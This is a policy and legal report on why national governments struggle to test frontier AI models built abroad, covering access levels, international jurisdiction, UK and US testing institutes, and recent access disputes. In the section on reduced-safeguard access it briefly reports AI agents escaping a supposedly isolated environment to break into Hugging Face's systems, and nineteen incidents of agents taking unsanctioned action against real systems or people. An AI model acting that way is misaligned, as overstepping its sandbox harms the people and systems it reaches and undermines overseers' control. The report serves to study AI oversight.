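# Jurisdictional limits on national governments testing foreign-developed AI models

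## Who tests frontier AI models, and what do testers need from the developer?

Several governments now test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Testers look for abilities that might harm people on a large scale, such as breaking into a hospital's network or guiding an amateur through dangerous biological work. AI companies run similar tests. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the first state testing body, gives two reasons for governments to test models as well: some of the questions draw on very sensitive national-security knowledge, and outsiders cannot verify what companies report about their own products.

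Most frontier models come from companies in the United States or China. Any other government that wants to test one is dealing with a foreign company's property. The model usually runs on computers the company controls, and the company's own government may not want to share it. In most cases the developer can refuse the test. The home state is the state where the developer is based, and the testing state is the one whose government wants to run the test.

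### The testing bodies

The oldest of these bodies is the UK's AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It tests advanced models, does research on AI safety and passes information between companies, governments and researchers. The UK government deliberately limited its role, so AISI does not regulate companies, certify any model as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. It still has some influence. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, and he presented this as AISI's belief, though not a certainty (Associated Press, 2026).

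The American counterpart, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice. By June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which houses the centre within the Commerce Department. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the centre's NIST page of the same name. An Associated Press story of 8 November 2026 also used the new name and reported that the centre had used the old one "until recently" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

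The centre most likely took its new name, abbreviated CAISSI, in the two weeks after an executive order of 29 September, and because of it. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* still used the old name on 20 July. The order, signed by President Donald Trump and printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST last edited its general topic page on the field, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day. A Reuters story of 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, already used CAISSI. The centre's published tests of 2026 carry the older abbreviation, CAISI.

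CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and examines the models of US adversaries for backdoors. Unlike AISI, it also has the task, assigned by NIST, of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That could easily include a foreign law that forced an American company to hand over a model for testing. CAISI is therefore under instructions to resist some of the requests foreign testers might make, although it is the office they would most naturally turn to for help.

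The office is also small. ABC News reported that its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, and that in November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It did request public comment on draft guidance later that month, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced.

In the European Union, the main body is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has an interest in models' hacking ability. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up institutes in 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and nineteen states that host no frontier developer, and found that almost every evaluation body among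 them lacks the power to act on its findings.

### What a test looks for

AISI's early plan named four areas to test: whether a model helps people who want to do harm, how it affects society, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it could escape human control. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results. One part of the assessment was a simulated 32-step cyberattack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest of them completed the attack six or seven times in ten.

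Governments can use numbers like these to track a danger over time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did this with a similar simulated attack. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one from eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65.

In biology, nobody wants the model to carry out the harmful task itself, so testers often measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. CAISI's draft guidance is about measuring uplift.

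A poor score is harder to interpret than a good one. A model that completes an attack in a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have refused, or may have been given the wrong tools. The UK government acknowledged at the outset that evaluations might not find the limits of what a system can do. How well testers can narrow down the reasons for a failure depends on what the developer gives them.

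### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is the public API, which any paying customer can use. The tester sends queries to a model running on computers owned by the developer or a cloud company. This shows what an ordinary user can get from the model and how easily someone can get around its safeguards with prompts. However, the testing happens too late to affect the release, and when the model doesn't do a task, it is hard to tell whether it refused or was unable to.

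Foreign governments can be refused access even to models that are sold to the public. The developer can close an account or decline to serve a country, and its home state can bar foreign users altogether. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

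Pre-release access lets testers find problems in a model before customers can use it, while the developer can still fix them or delay the launch. To get this access, a government needs either an agreement with the developer or a law. CAISI uses agreements. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing them, and that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST, the companies take part voluntarily, so even testers from the developers' home state depend on their consent. A foreign government needs the same consent, and also depends on the home state not objecting.

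For testing dangerous capabilities, access to a version with safeguards removed or weakened matters more than early access. Safeguards include the refusals trained into a model and the filters placed around it. Attackers sometimes get past both, so a government wants to know what the model can do without them. When AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. If they had tested the versions that customers get, they would probably have recorded more refusals and a smaller American lead.

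Only the developer of a closed model can supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, and it has good reason to hesitate, because it must trust the tester to contain the model. In July 2026, several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face's production systems from an environment that OpenAI believed to be isolated. Government testers have had similar trouble. Schwab and colleagues cite AISI's own count of nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

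Testers cannot learn everything they need by querying a model. They also need internal documents and conversations with staff to find out what the developer trained the model on, what its own tests found (including unpublished results), and what changed between the version the government saw and the version that went on sale. Staff can also explain how to get the best performance out of the model. This helps with a problem that AISI's founding paper listed for research, which is that evaluators tend to underestimate what a system can do. The developer can refuse to share this information on grounds of trade secrecy, and its home state may also restrict disclosure, since export law can cover technical information as well as software.

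The fullest access a developer can give a tester is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer. A tester can also use them to train away the model's safeguards, study its internal workings, repeat a test on exactly the same version years later, and keep secret test questions on government machines. A company that makes its money by selling access has strong reason to refuse, because it cannot recall a leaked copy, and its home state can require a licence for the transfer. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and neither the company nor the state can take them back after release. A tester of an open-weight model mainly needs hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot presented as an open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than an ordinary server can hold in memory.

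This ordering is rough. A government may download a model's weights without knowing anything about the developer's unpublished test results. It may also have good contacts among the developer's staff but no access to the weights.

### Where the developers are

A testing state has to persuade only a few companies, nearly all of them in two countries. Schwab and colleagues treat a state as host to a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. France and Canada are their boundary cases. Mistral AI, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both below the threshold.

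Training compute is a crude measure, since outsiders have to estimate it and an efficient company can do more with less, but the hardware figures support the same conclusion. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At the lower rate, a budget that pays for a leading model today would pay for a quarter of one in two years. A state that dislikes depending on foreign developers therefore cannot easily build up a domestic developer whose models it could test instead.

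Chinese companies now lead in open-weight releases, so a government can often get a strong Chinese model without asking anyone. The strongest American models are mostly closed, so the developer's consent matters most for testing them.

### Three obstacles that look alike

A government may fail to get a model tested because it has no statute, because its statute does not apply abroad, or because the developer's home state forbids the test. These cases look much the same from outside, since the tester has no model in any of them, but they call for different remedies.

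The most common obstacle is the lack of a law requiring developers to submit their models for testing. Without one, any developer, domestic or foreign, can lawfully refuse. A national legislature can fix this on its own by passing such a law. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and only 22 per cent of the provisions they collected are in binding law. When the non-EU jurisdictions address models themselves, rather than the products companies build on them, they mostly create a capacity to observe without imposing duties on developers.

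A legislature can pass a law that applies to a company in California and still have no means of making the company obey. International lawyers distinguish a state's jurisdiction to prescribe, its authority to make rules for a person or an act, from its jurisdiction to enforce, its authority to compel compliance, which normally stops at the border. A state may fine a foreign developer under its own law but find nothing on its territory to seize. Schwab and colleagues write that these states have to govern models made by companies they "cannot license or tax". Any leverage comes from what the developer has or wants inside the testing state, such as an office, staff or customers.

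A prohibition in the developer's home state can prevent a test even when the developer is willing and the testing state has an excellent statute. A company that faces criminal penalties at home for an unlicensed export will not risk them for a foreign institute's test. Only the home state can lift the prohibition, by granting a licence or withdrawing the order, so the testing state has to seek a remedy through diplomacy.

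The cause of a shutdown is easy to misread. After the June 2026 directive, foreign users saw a company switch off its product. The company was acting on a government order, though the text of that order required only licences for foreigners. A foreign ministry that responded by drafting a law against uncooperative AI companies would have targeted the wrong party.

A state with no testing statute, no Anthropic or OpenAI office on its territory and no influence with the US government faces all three obstacles at once. Passing a law would remove only the first. The EU already has a statute, so any difficulties it has must come from enforcement abroad, from the developer's home state, or from what the statute leaves out.

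## What can a state lawfully demand from a company abroad?

Lawyers usually trace the distinction between jurisdiction to prescribe and jurisdiction to enforce to a 1927 judgment about a collision at sea.

### The Lotus judgment

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. After the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

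France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless some rule forbade it. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The majority held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to people, property and acts outside their territory, limited only by specific prohibitions. It found no such prohibition here because the offence had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which counted as Turkish territory.

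The majority was much stricter about enforcement. Unless a treaty or custom allows it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey could punish Demons because he had come to Constantinople. If the Lotus had sailed home instead, Turkish police could not have gone to France to arrest him. For the same reason, a government that wants to test an American model may not send inspectors to the developer's offices in California or have its police copy the weights from servers there.

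The 1927 *Lotus* judgment left states largely free to apply their laws to conduct abroad, but that part of it has since lost support. Later treaties reversed the result for ship collisions. The Dutch judge Loder had already argued, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, that no national law could bind anyone outside the national territory. Most international lawyers now hold a position between his and the majority's. They think a state may make a rule that reaches abroad if it has one of several recognised grounds for doing so.

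### The accepted grounds

Suppose a company trains a model in California, people use it in Chile, and the Chilean government wants to regulate it.

Territory is a state's safest legal basis for making demands of a foreign company. Chile, for example, can regulate the sale of subscriptions to a foreign model in Chile, a Chilean bank's use of it, and the operation of servers in a data centre near Santiago. Although the model was trained elsewhere, Chile can make a government test a condition of supplying it in Chile. The rule remains territorial even though the company must act in California to comply. The EU's AI Act similarly attaches most of its duties to placing a model on the EU market.

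A state can also regulate conduct abroad that has harmful effects at home. This basis for jurisdiction is most developed in competition law. In the Alcoa case of 1945, an American court applied US antitrust law to foreign agreements that were meant to affect American imports and did. In a 2017 case about Intel, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can apply to foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. If criminals used the Californian model to shut down a Chilean hospital, Chile could try to justify rules for the developer on this basis. A test before release is harder to justify, because no harm has happened yet. The developer would also argue that any harm depends on what a third party chooses to do with the model.

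Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its nationals, including companies formed under its law, wherever they act. For frontier models, this mostly helps the United States, which can give an American company orders about models it runs anywhere. Chile could use the principle against a Chilean subsidiary but not against the American parent. Chile could also claim authority over a Chilean engineer working in San Francisco, but that engineer probably has no right to hand over an employer's model.

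The protective principle covers acts abroad that threaten a state's security or basic functions, the standard example being forgery of its currency. Even Loder mentioned an exception for offences against a state's security or credit. A government might argue that the principle also covers the release of a model able to break into power stations. But the traditional cases concern acts directed against the state, and a company that releases a general-purpose model in California isn't directing that act against any foreign state.

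Several states can have authority over the same model at once, and international law has no firm rule about which of them should give way. Chile would therefore do best to make testing a condition of supplying a model there, because other states are least likely to dispute that basis for authority. However, a company can avoid the test by staying out of Chile, and attackers elsewhere could still use its model against Chilean targets.

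### How courts read demands for documents

Even when international law allows a rule to apply abroad, a national court will ask whether the legislature intended it to. British courts presume that Parliament legislates only for the United Kingdom unless a statute's wording or purpose indicates otherwise. Two cases about documents held by foreign parent companies had opposite results.

The UK Supreme Court decided *KBR v Serious Fraud Office* in February 2021. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates bribery and complex fraud, was looking into a British subsidiary of KBR Inc, an American company with no fixed place of business in the UK. The SFO issued a notice under the Criminal Justice Act 1987 ordering KBR Inc to produce documents held outside the country. The High Court upheld the notice, reasoning that a foreign company must comply if it has a "sufficient connection" with the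 UK. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision, according to Dechert's *Stop in the name of the Law* (2021).

The 1987 Act lets the SFO demand documents from the person under investigation "or any other person". The judges refused to extend those words to documents that a foreign company holds abroad. Mansell and Hughes, in *The not so long arm of the law*, welcomed the ruling because it respected mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another to collect evidence for it. They also cited comity, the consideration that states owe to one another's legal systems. If the SFO could send its own demand to a company in Texas, it would have little reason to use the procedure, and the American authorities would have no say. A British company, by contrast, cannot avoid an SFO demand just by keeping its files overseas.

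The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had more success when it investigated whether carmakers had coordinated over the recycling of old vehicles. As Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Spiele ohne Grenzen?* recounts, the CMA addressed its notice to BMW's UK company, the German parent and "any other legal entities within the same undertaking". The UK company replied that it could not obtain the parent's documents. The parent refused to respond because its advisers thought the CMA had no power over it, and Volkswagen's parent took a similar line. The CMA then fined BMW's parent the maximum amount, which Macfarlanes puts at £30,000 plus £15,000 for each day of further delay.

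In February 2023 the Competition Appeal Tribunal and the High Court ruled for the carmakers in a joint judgment. Bird & Bird's *Court of Appeal confirms the CMA has the power* reports that they called the CMA's position "obviously wrong" and "aggressively extraterritorial". The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024) and restored the CMA's power to demand documents from companies overseas.

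Part of the difference lies in the wording. The CMA relied on a definition under which a "person" in this part of the Competition Act "includes any undertaking" (Cleary Gottlieb, 2023). In competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies in several countries. The statute's purpose also mattered. Companies can fix a market in Britain through an agreement made in Munich, and LexBlog reports that the Court of Appeal thought a CMA without power over foreign companies would face a "gaping lacuna" in its ability to do its job.

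A legislature that wants to test foreign models should therefore name developers abroad in the statute. If it only gives its testing institute a power over "any person", a court may read that power as narrowly as the Supreme Court read the SFO's. The legislature should also decide whether it wants documents, which the SFO and the CMA sought, or access to the model itself. A power to demand documents could give testers a company's internal test results and safety reports, but to run their own experiments they need a statute that requires access to a working model.

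### Control of data and the CLOUD Act

A company can keep its data in one country and retrieve it from another. In 2013, American investigators in a drugs case obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in a data centre in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could fetch the emails without leaving the United States, so it would not be enforcing the warrant in Ireland.

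A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but before it could rule, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. The law requires a communications provider within US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether it stores the data in the US or abroad. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot.

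If a testing state adopted the same approach, the location of the servers would matter less than who can log in to them. A Chilean subsidiary could hand over a model's weights if its researchers can download them from Virginia, but not if it only sells subscriptions. The carmakers' case depended partly on this distinction. Travers Smith notes that nobody disputed the UK subsidiaries' duty to produce overseas documents they controlled, and that the parties fought over documents that only the parents controlled. An AI company decides what each office can access, so it can limit in advance what a local court order could obtain.

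American law generally forbids providers to disclose the content of communications to foreign authorities. The CLOUD Act also allows the US government to make agreements that lift this ban for partner countries, whose police can then send orders for data in serious criminal cases directly to American companies. Britain signed the first such agreement in 2019. These agreements are a precedent for a home state agreeing to let its companies answer foreign demands, though they have nothing to do with model testing.

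### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain has tried to regulate the American message board 4chan, which has users in the UK but no office there. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites to protect users from illegal content and children from pornography. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that the Act has no "country of origin" rule, so operating from the United States does not exempt a website. According to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026), about 7 per cent of 4chan's 20 million monthly visitors are in the UK. Ofcom, the communications regulator, decided on that basis that the Act covered the site.

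Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records that Ofcom demanded the site's written assessment of the risk from illegal content in April 2025 and later asked for figures on its worldwide revenue. 4chan supplied neither. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October, plus £100 for each day of delay. In March 2026, Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for failing to check users' ages.

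By then 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C. In their August 2025 complaint, they claimed that the regulator had violated their constitutional rights to free speech and to protection against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. They also objected that Ofcom had emailed its demands instead of using the mutual legal assistance treaty between the US and the UK. This objection was similar to the concern behind the KBR ruling.

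Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' case against Ofcom on 15 September 2026. Curcio (2026) explains in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that foreign government agencies are immune from most lawsuits in the United States, and that the judge rejected the argument that Ofcom had lost its immunity by acting commercially. Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the Constitution. In his view, the forums were using the American courts as "a sword against Ofcom", when they should use them as a shield if Ofcom ever tried to collect from them.

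Since neither company has a presence abroad, Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to help it collect the fines, and the court might well refuse. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge's remarks that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and that they do not have to enforce foreign penal judgments even when those are constitutional. These remarks do not bind later courts, and Byrne, as 4chan's lawyer, has an interest in emphasizing them. But American courts have long been reluctant to enforce other countries' penalties.

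AI developers could use the penal-judgment argument too. A foreign fine for refusing a test of a model's hacking ability would look like a penalty, and an American court could decline to enforce it for that reason alone. The company would not have to show that the test violates free speech, which might be difficult.

Ofcom's investigation of 4chan remained open at its last published update, in April 2026. The regulator has also had trouble collecting fines from other sites. In October its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines under the Act, according to a report reproduced in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (2026). Four of the sites had blocked British users and three had changed nothing. Dawes accepted that if foreign courts prevented Ofcom from recovering the money, it would at some point have to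 give up.

Ofcom can still ask a British court to order payment companies, advertisers and internet providers to cut a site off. Byrne expects Ofcom to try to block 4chan and writes that his client is prepared for this. Blocking would keep some British users away from a website's content, but it would not help the government test an AI model.

Ofcom is stronger than the unpaid fines suggest. Byrne writes that it sent demands to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. This is a partisan's rough count, and it doesn't show how many of the others fully complied. But it suggests that most companies respond in some way to a lawful demand, even when the regulator would struggle to compel them.

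Large companies with a business in Britain have more to lose by ignoring Ofcom. Meta, X and TikTok challenged its demands for data in the High Court and lost on 30 October 2026. LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* reports that the companies had argued that collecting the data would cost millions of pounds, but the judges found that they had not sufficiently explained the burden. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) says the court will let Ofcom decide what information it requires so long as the decision is rational, but will judge for itself whether a demand is proportionate. In Britain, at least, the leading AI developers resemble Meta more than 4chan, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices there.

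### Blocking laws

Besides protecting a company from foreign fines, its home state can forbid it to comply with the foreign order. Lawyers call such a prohibition a blocking law. A French law of 1968, widened in 1980, makes it a crime to hand over commercial or technical information for use in foreign proceedings unless the request comes through treaty channels. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets a minister forbid compliance with certain foreign demands. An EU regulation of 1996 prohibits European companies from obeying certain American sanctions, and Chinese data law restricts what companies may give to foreign courts and police.

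A blocking law leaves the company with two conflicting orders. Courts in the country making the demand may not excuse the company for obeying the blocking law. In a 1987 case involving the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court held that France's blocking law did not prevent American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence. French prosecutors had rarely enforced the law, so a company with business in America usually had more to fear from the American court.

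For a frontier developer in California, the balance would probably favor the opposite result, since its managers and most of its computers and money are in the United States. An American export ban would affect it in the same way as a blocking law.

Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would discourage foreign demands by exposing the agencies that make them to lawsuits. According to Byrne, who campaigns for GRANITE, either bill would remove the immunity of foreign agencies that try to censor Americans and let the targets sue them in federal court. Ofcom would lose the immunity defence that won its case in September. An American company could still choose to comply with a foreign order.

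The bills respond to a perception in American politics, described by Smith (2026) in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, that British and EU online safety laws overreach. Demanding to test a model for dangerous abilities is fairly different from censorship, but whether the bills would put a testing institute at risk would depend on their final wording.

### One statute and three developers

Suppose Chile passes a law requiring every developer of a frontier model to give a national testing institute access to it thirty days before release. The law expressly covers foreign companies if they plan to offer the model in Chile or if the model could cause serious harm there. Three American developers refuse to comply.

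Company A has a research office in Santiago. The rule clearly applies to the local subsidiary and to the parent's business in Chile. A court can fine the subsidiary, freeze its bank account, seize its equipment and summon its managers. If it fines the parent, it may be able to seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary, since those are property in Chile.

Whether Chile can gain access to the model depends on how the company has set up its systems. If researchers in Santiago can use the unreleased model, a judge can order the office to give the institute the same access. Headquarters could cancel the researchers' accounts within minutes, though anyone in Santiago who helped it defy a court order might face punishment. If the weights are on a local server, police can seize the machine, but an encrypted copy is useless without the key, which may be in California. Even with a readable copy,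 Chile would have to run the model without the developer's help. The company may also respond by closing the office, which would eliminate jobs in Chile and leave the government with less influence over the next model.

Company B has Chilean customers but no office in Chile, and it runs the model on computers in the United States. The rule still applies because the company supplies the model in Chile. Chile can forbid further sales and order internet providers to block the service. A court may also be able to seize money that Chilean customers owe the company. That sum is probably small compared with a fine based on worldwide revenue, and it stops growing once sales stop. To collect the rest, Chile would have to go to an American court, where it would face the same objections as Ofcom. Chile cannot compel access to the unreleased model. After release, the institute can buy access like any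 other customer until the company closes its account.

Company C has no office in Chile and offers nothing there. Chile would have to justify the rule by the model's possible effects on the country or by the protective principle, and the company would have a serious argument that neither ground applies. Chile could still impose a fine, but it would have no assets to seize if the company didn't pay. The fine might matter if the company later wanted to enter the market or if one of its directors landed in Santiago, as Demons landed in Constantinople in the Lotus case. Chile could not obtain the model itself unless the company published the weights.

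Chile could also require foreign developers to appoint a local representative, as the EU's AI Act does for non-EU providers of general-purpose models. The institute could then deliver its orders to someone in Santiago, which would help with 4chan's complaint about emailed notices. But the representative might be a small law firm with no access to the model and none of the developer's money. Chile could make the firm liable for its client's fines, though few firms would then take the work without some security. Company C could ignore the duty to appoint a representative just as it ignored the duty to allow a test. Chile has more bargaining power with Company B, and could require it to leave a deposit in a Chilean bank before it sells anything.

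## How does Britain test American models without legal powers?

Britain is in a stronger position than Chile would be because the leading American developers have offices in Britain, but no British law requires them to submit models for testing. AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. For access before release, it depends on agreements that a developer can stop honouring at any time. In April 2026 these agreements gave AISI a model that no other foreign government received for testing, but in September they failed to provide access before release to at least one model.

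### What the agreements cover

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, and the AI Security Institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing. Sixteen companies made further safety commitments at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but the four pledges listed in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) do not include giving governments access to models. The companies pledged to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one.

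AISI also has agreements with individual developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The government announced an agreement with Anthropic in February 2025, on the day it renamed AISI. DSIT's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, presents the agreement as being about using AI to help the economy grow. Britain therefore wants investment from a company whose models it also wants to test, which may make ministers reluctant to complain in public when testers don't get access.

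Governments usually put such arrangements in a memorandum of understanding, which records intentions but creates no legally enforceable duties, so AISI has no legal remedy if a developer withdraws. The developer decides which models AISI can test, how long before launch it can test them, and which safeguards to switch off for the test. After the test, the developer also decides whether to fix any problems found and whether to release the model.

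Voluntary access can still go well beyond what a customer gets. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* recounts that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described voluntary work with AISI and its American counterpart to test and strengthen their models' safeguards. An earlier AISI post had described "deep system access" supplied by the developers. This kind of help would be hard to get by court order, because engineers must be willing to explain how their systems work.

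### What developers get in return

Developers get free testing by specialists. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. AISI can also draw on secret national-security knowledge, which was one of the UK government's original reasons for testing models itself. A company may not know, for example, whether its model's advice about a weapon is correct.

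Independent testing can also make a developer's claims about its own model more credible. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports.

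AISI is also discreet about the models it tests. When it first published test results, in May 2024, it would not name the models or the companies. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

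Ministers sometimes name models that AISI has had access to. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with "both Mythos and Fable" before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Given the date, the minister most likely meant Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Since the government announces successes more readily than refusals, the public record probably makes AISI's access look more complete than it has been.

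AISI's San Francisco office is part of the same effort to stay on good terms with developers. When the institute announced the office in May 2024, it had just over 30 technical staff, all in London. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the institute wanted to be near companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, work more closely with the American institute, and hire engineers from the Bay Area. The office adds nothing to Britain's legal authority, but a voluntary system depends on personal contact, and tests are easier to arrange with people nearby.

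### The early complaints and the case for a statute

In spring 2024, months after the agreements, Politico reported that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access they had promised for their latest models. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also found that AISI had been unable to test some models before release. As Rowe writes in *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. Naming a company was about the strongest sanction available, because the companies had not broken any law.

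The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, argued in May 2024 that Britain should replace the voluntary approach with statutory powers. Its *Safety first?* objects to the voluntary system partly because companies can refuse access and influence the tests. Evaluators told the Institute's researchers that current methods suited the companies better than the public or regulators. The researchers believe companies prioritise testing performance and problems that could embarrass them, even when other problems matter more to society. AISI also had no power to stop a release or to demand more tests first. Computer Weekly quotes the conclusion that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

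Some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's objections would also apply to compulsory tests. The institute pointed out that a developer can train a model on the test questions, that a small change to a model can invalidate an earlier result, and that a laboratory test cannot show how a model will behave in a hospital or a school. AISI accepted much of this, replying that users might behave in ways its tests had not anticipated.

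The main argument against giving AISI regulatory powers is that it would lose developers' trust. The Tony Blair Institute, in a position paper written with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommended that AISI become an independent statutory body but not a regulator. Developers talk openly to AISI partly because it can't punish them. If it could block a launch, their lawyers would probably check every answer, and the companies might supply only what the law required, leaving AISI with a guaranteed right to test the model but less help in testing it well.

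The strength of this argument depends on what the voluntary system can guarantee. If developers reliably share their models with a friendly institute, Britain would take a real risk by making the relationship less friendly. In September 2026, AISI lost access to a model even though it had no regulatory powers and got on well with the developer, which weakened the assumption that developers reliably share models with a friendly institute.

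### September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, on 1 September 2026. It limited access to approved partners and did not give the model to AISI. In its announcement, quoted in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to give access to more partners, including foreign ones.

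On 7 September Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director. In the letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), he complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, and asked for a reply by 15 September. He did not mention Mythos 5.1, so the correspondence began as a dispute about AISI's accountability to Parliament.

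The Financial Times had reported by 9 September that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and comparable American organisations did get access. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported a related fear, that only Washington would review frontier models in future. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

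De Zoete made the same point about Astra in his reply to Liam Byrne. On Mythos 5.1, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear at release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI spoke daily with Anthropic and other companies, and had long-standing arrangements to test models from major developers. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* quoted the letter on 25 September.

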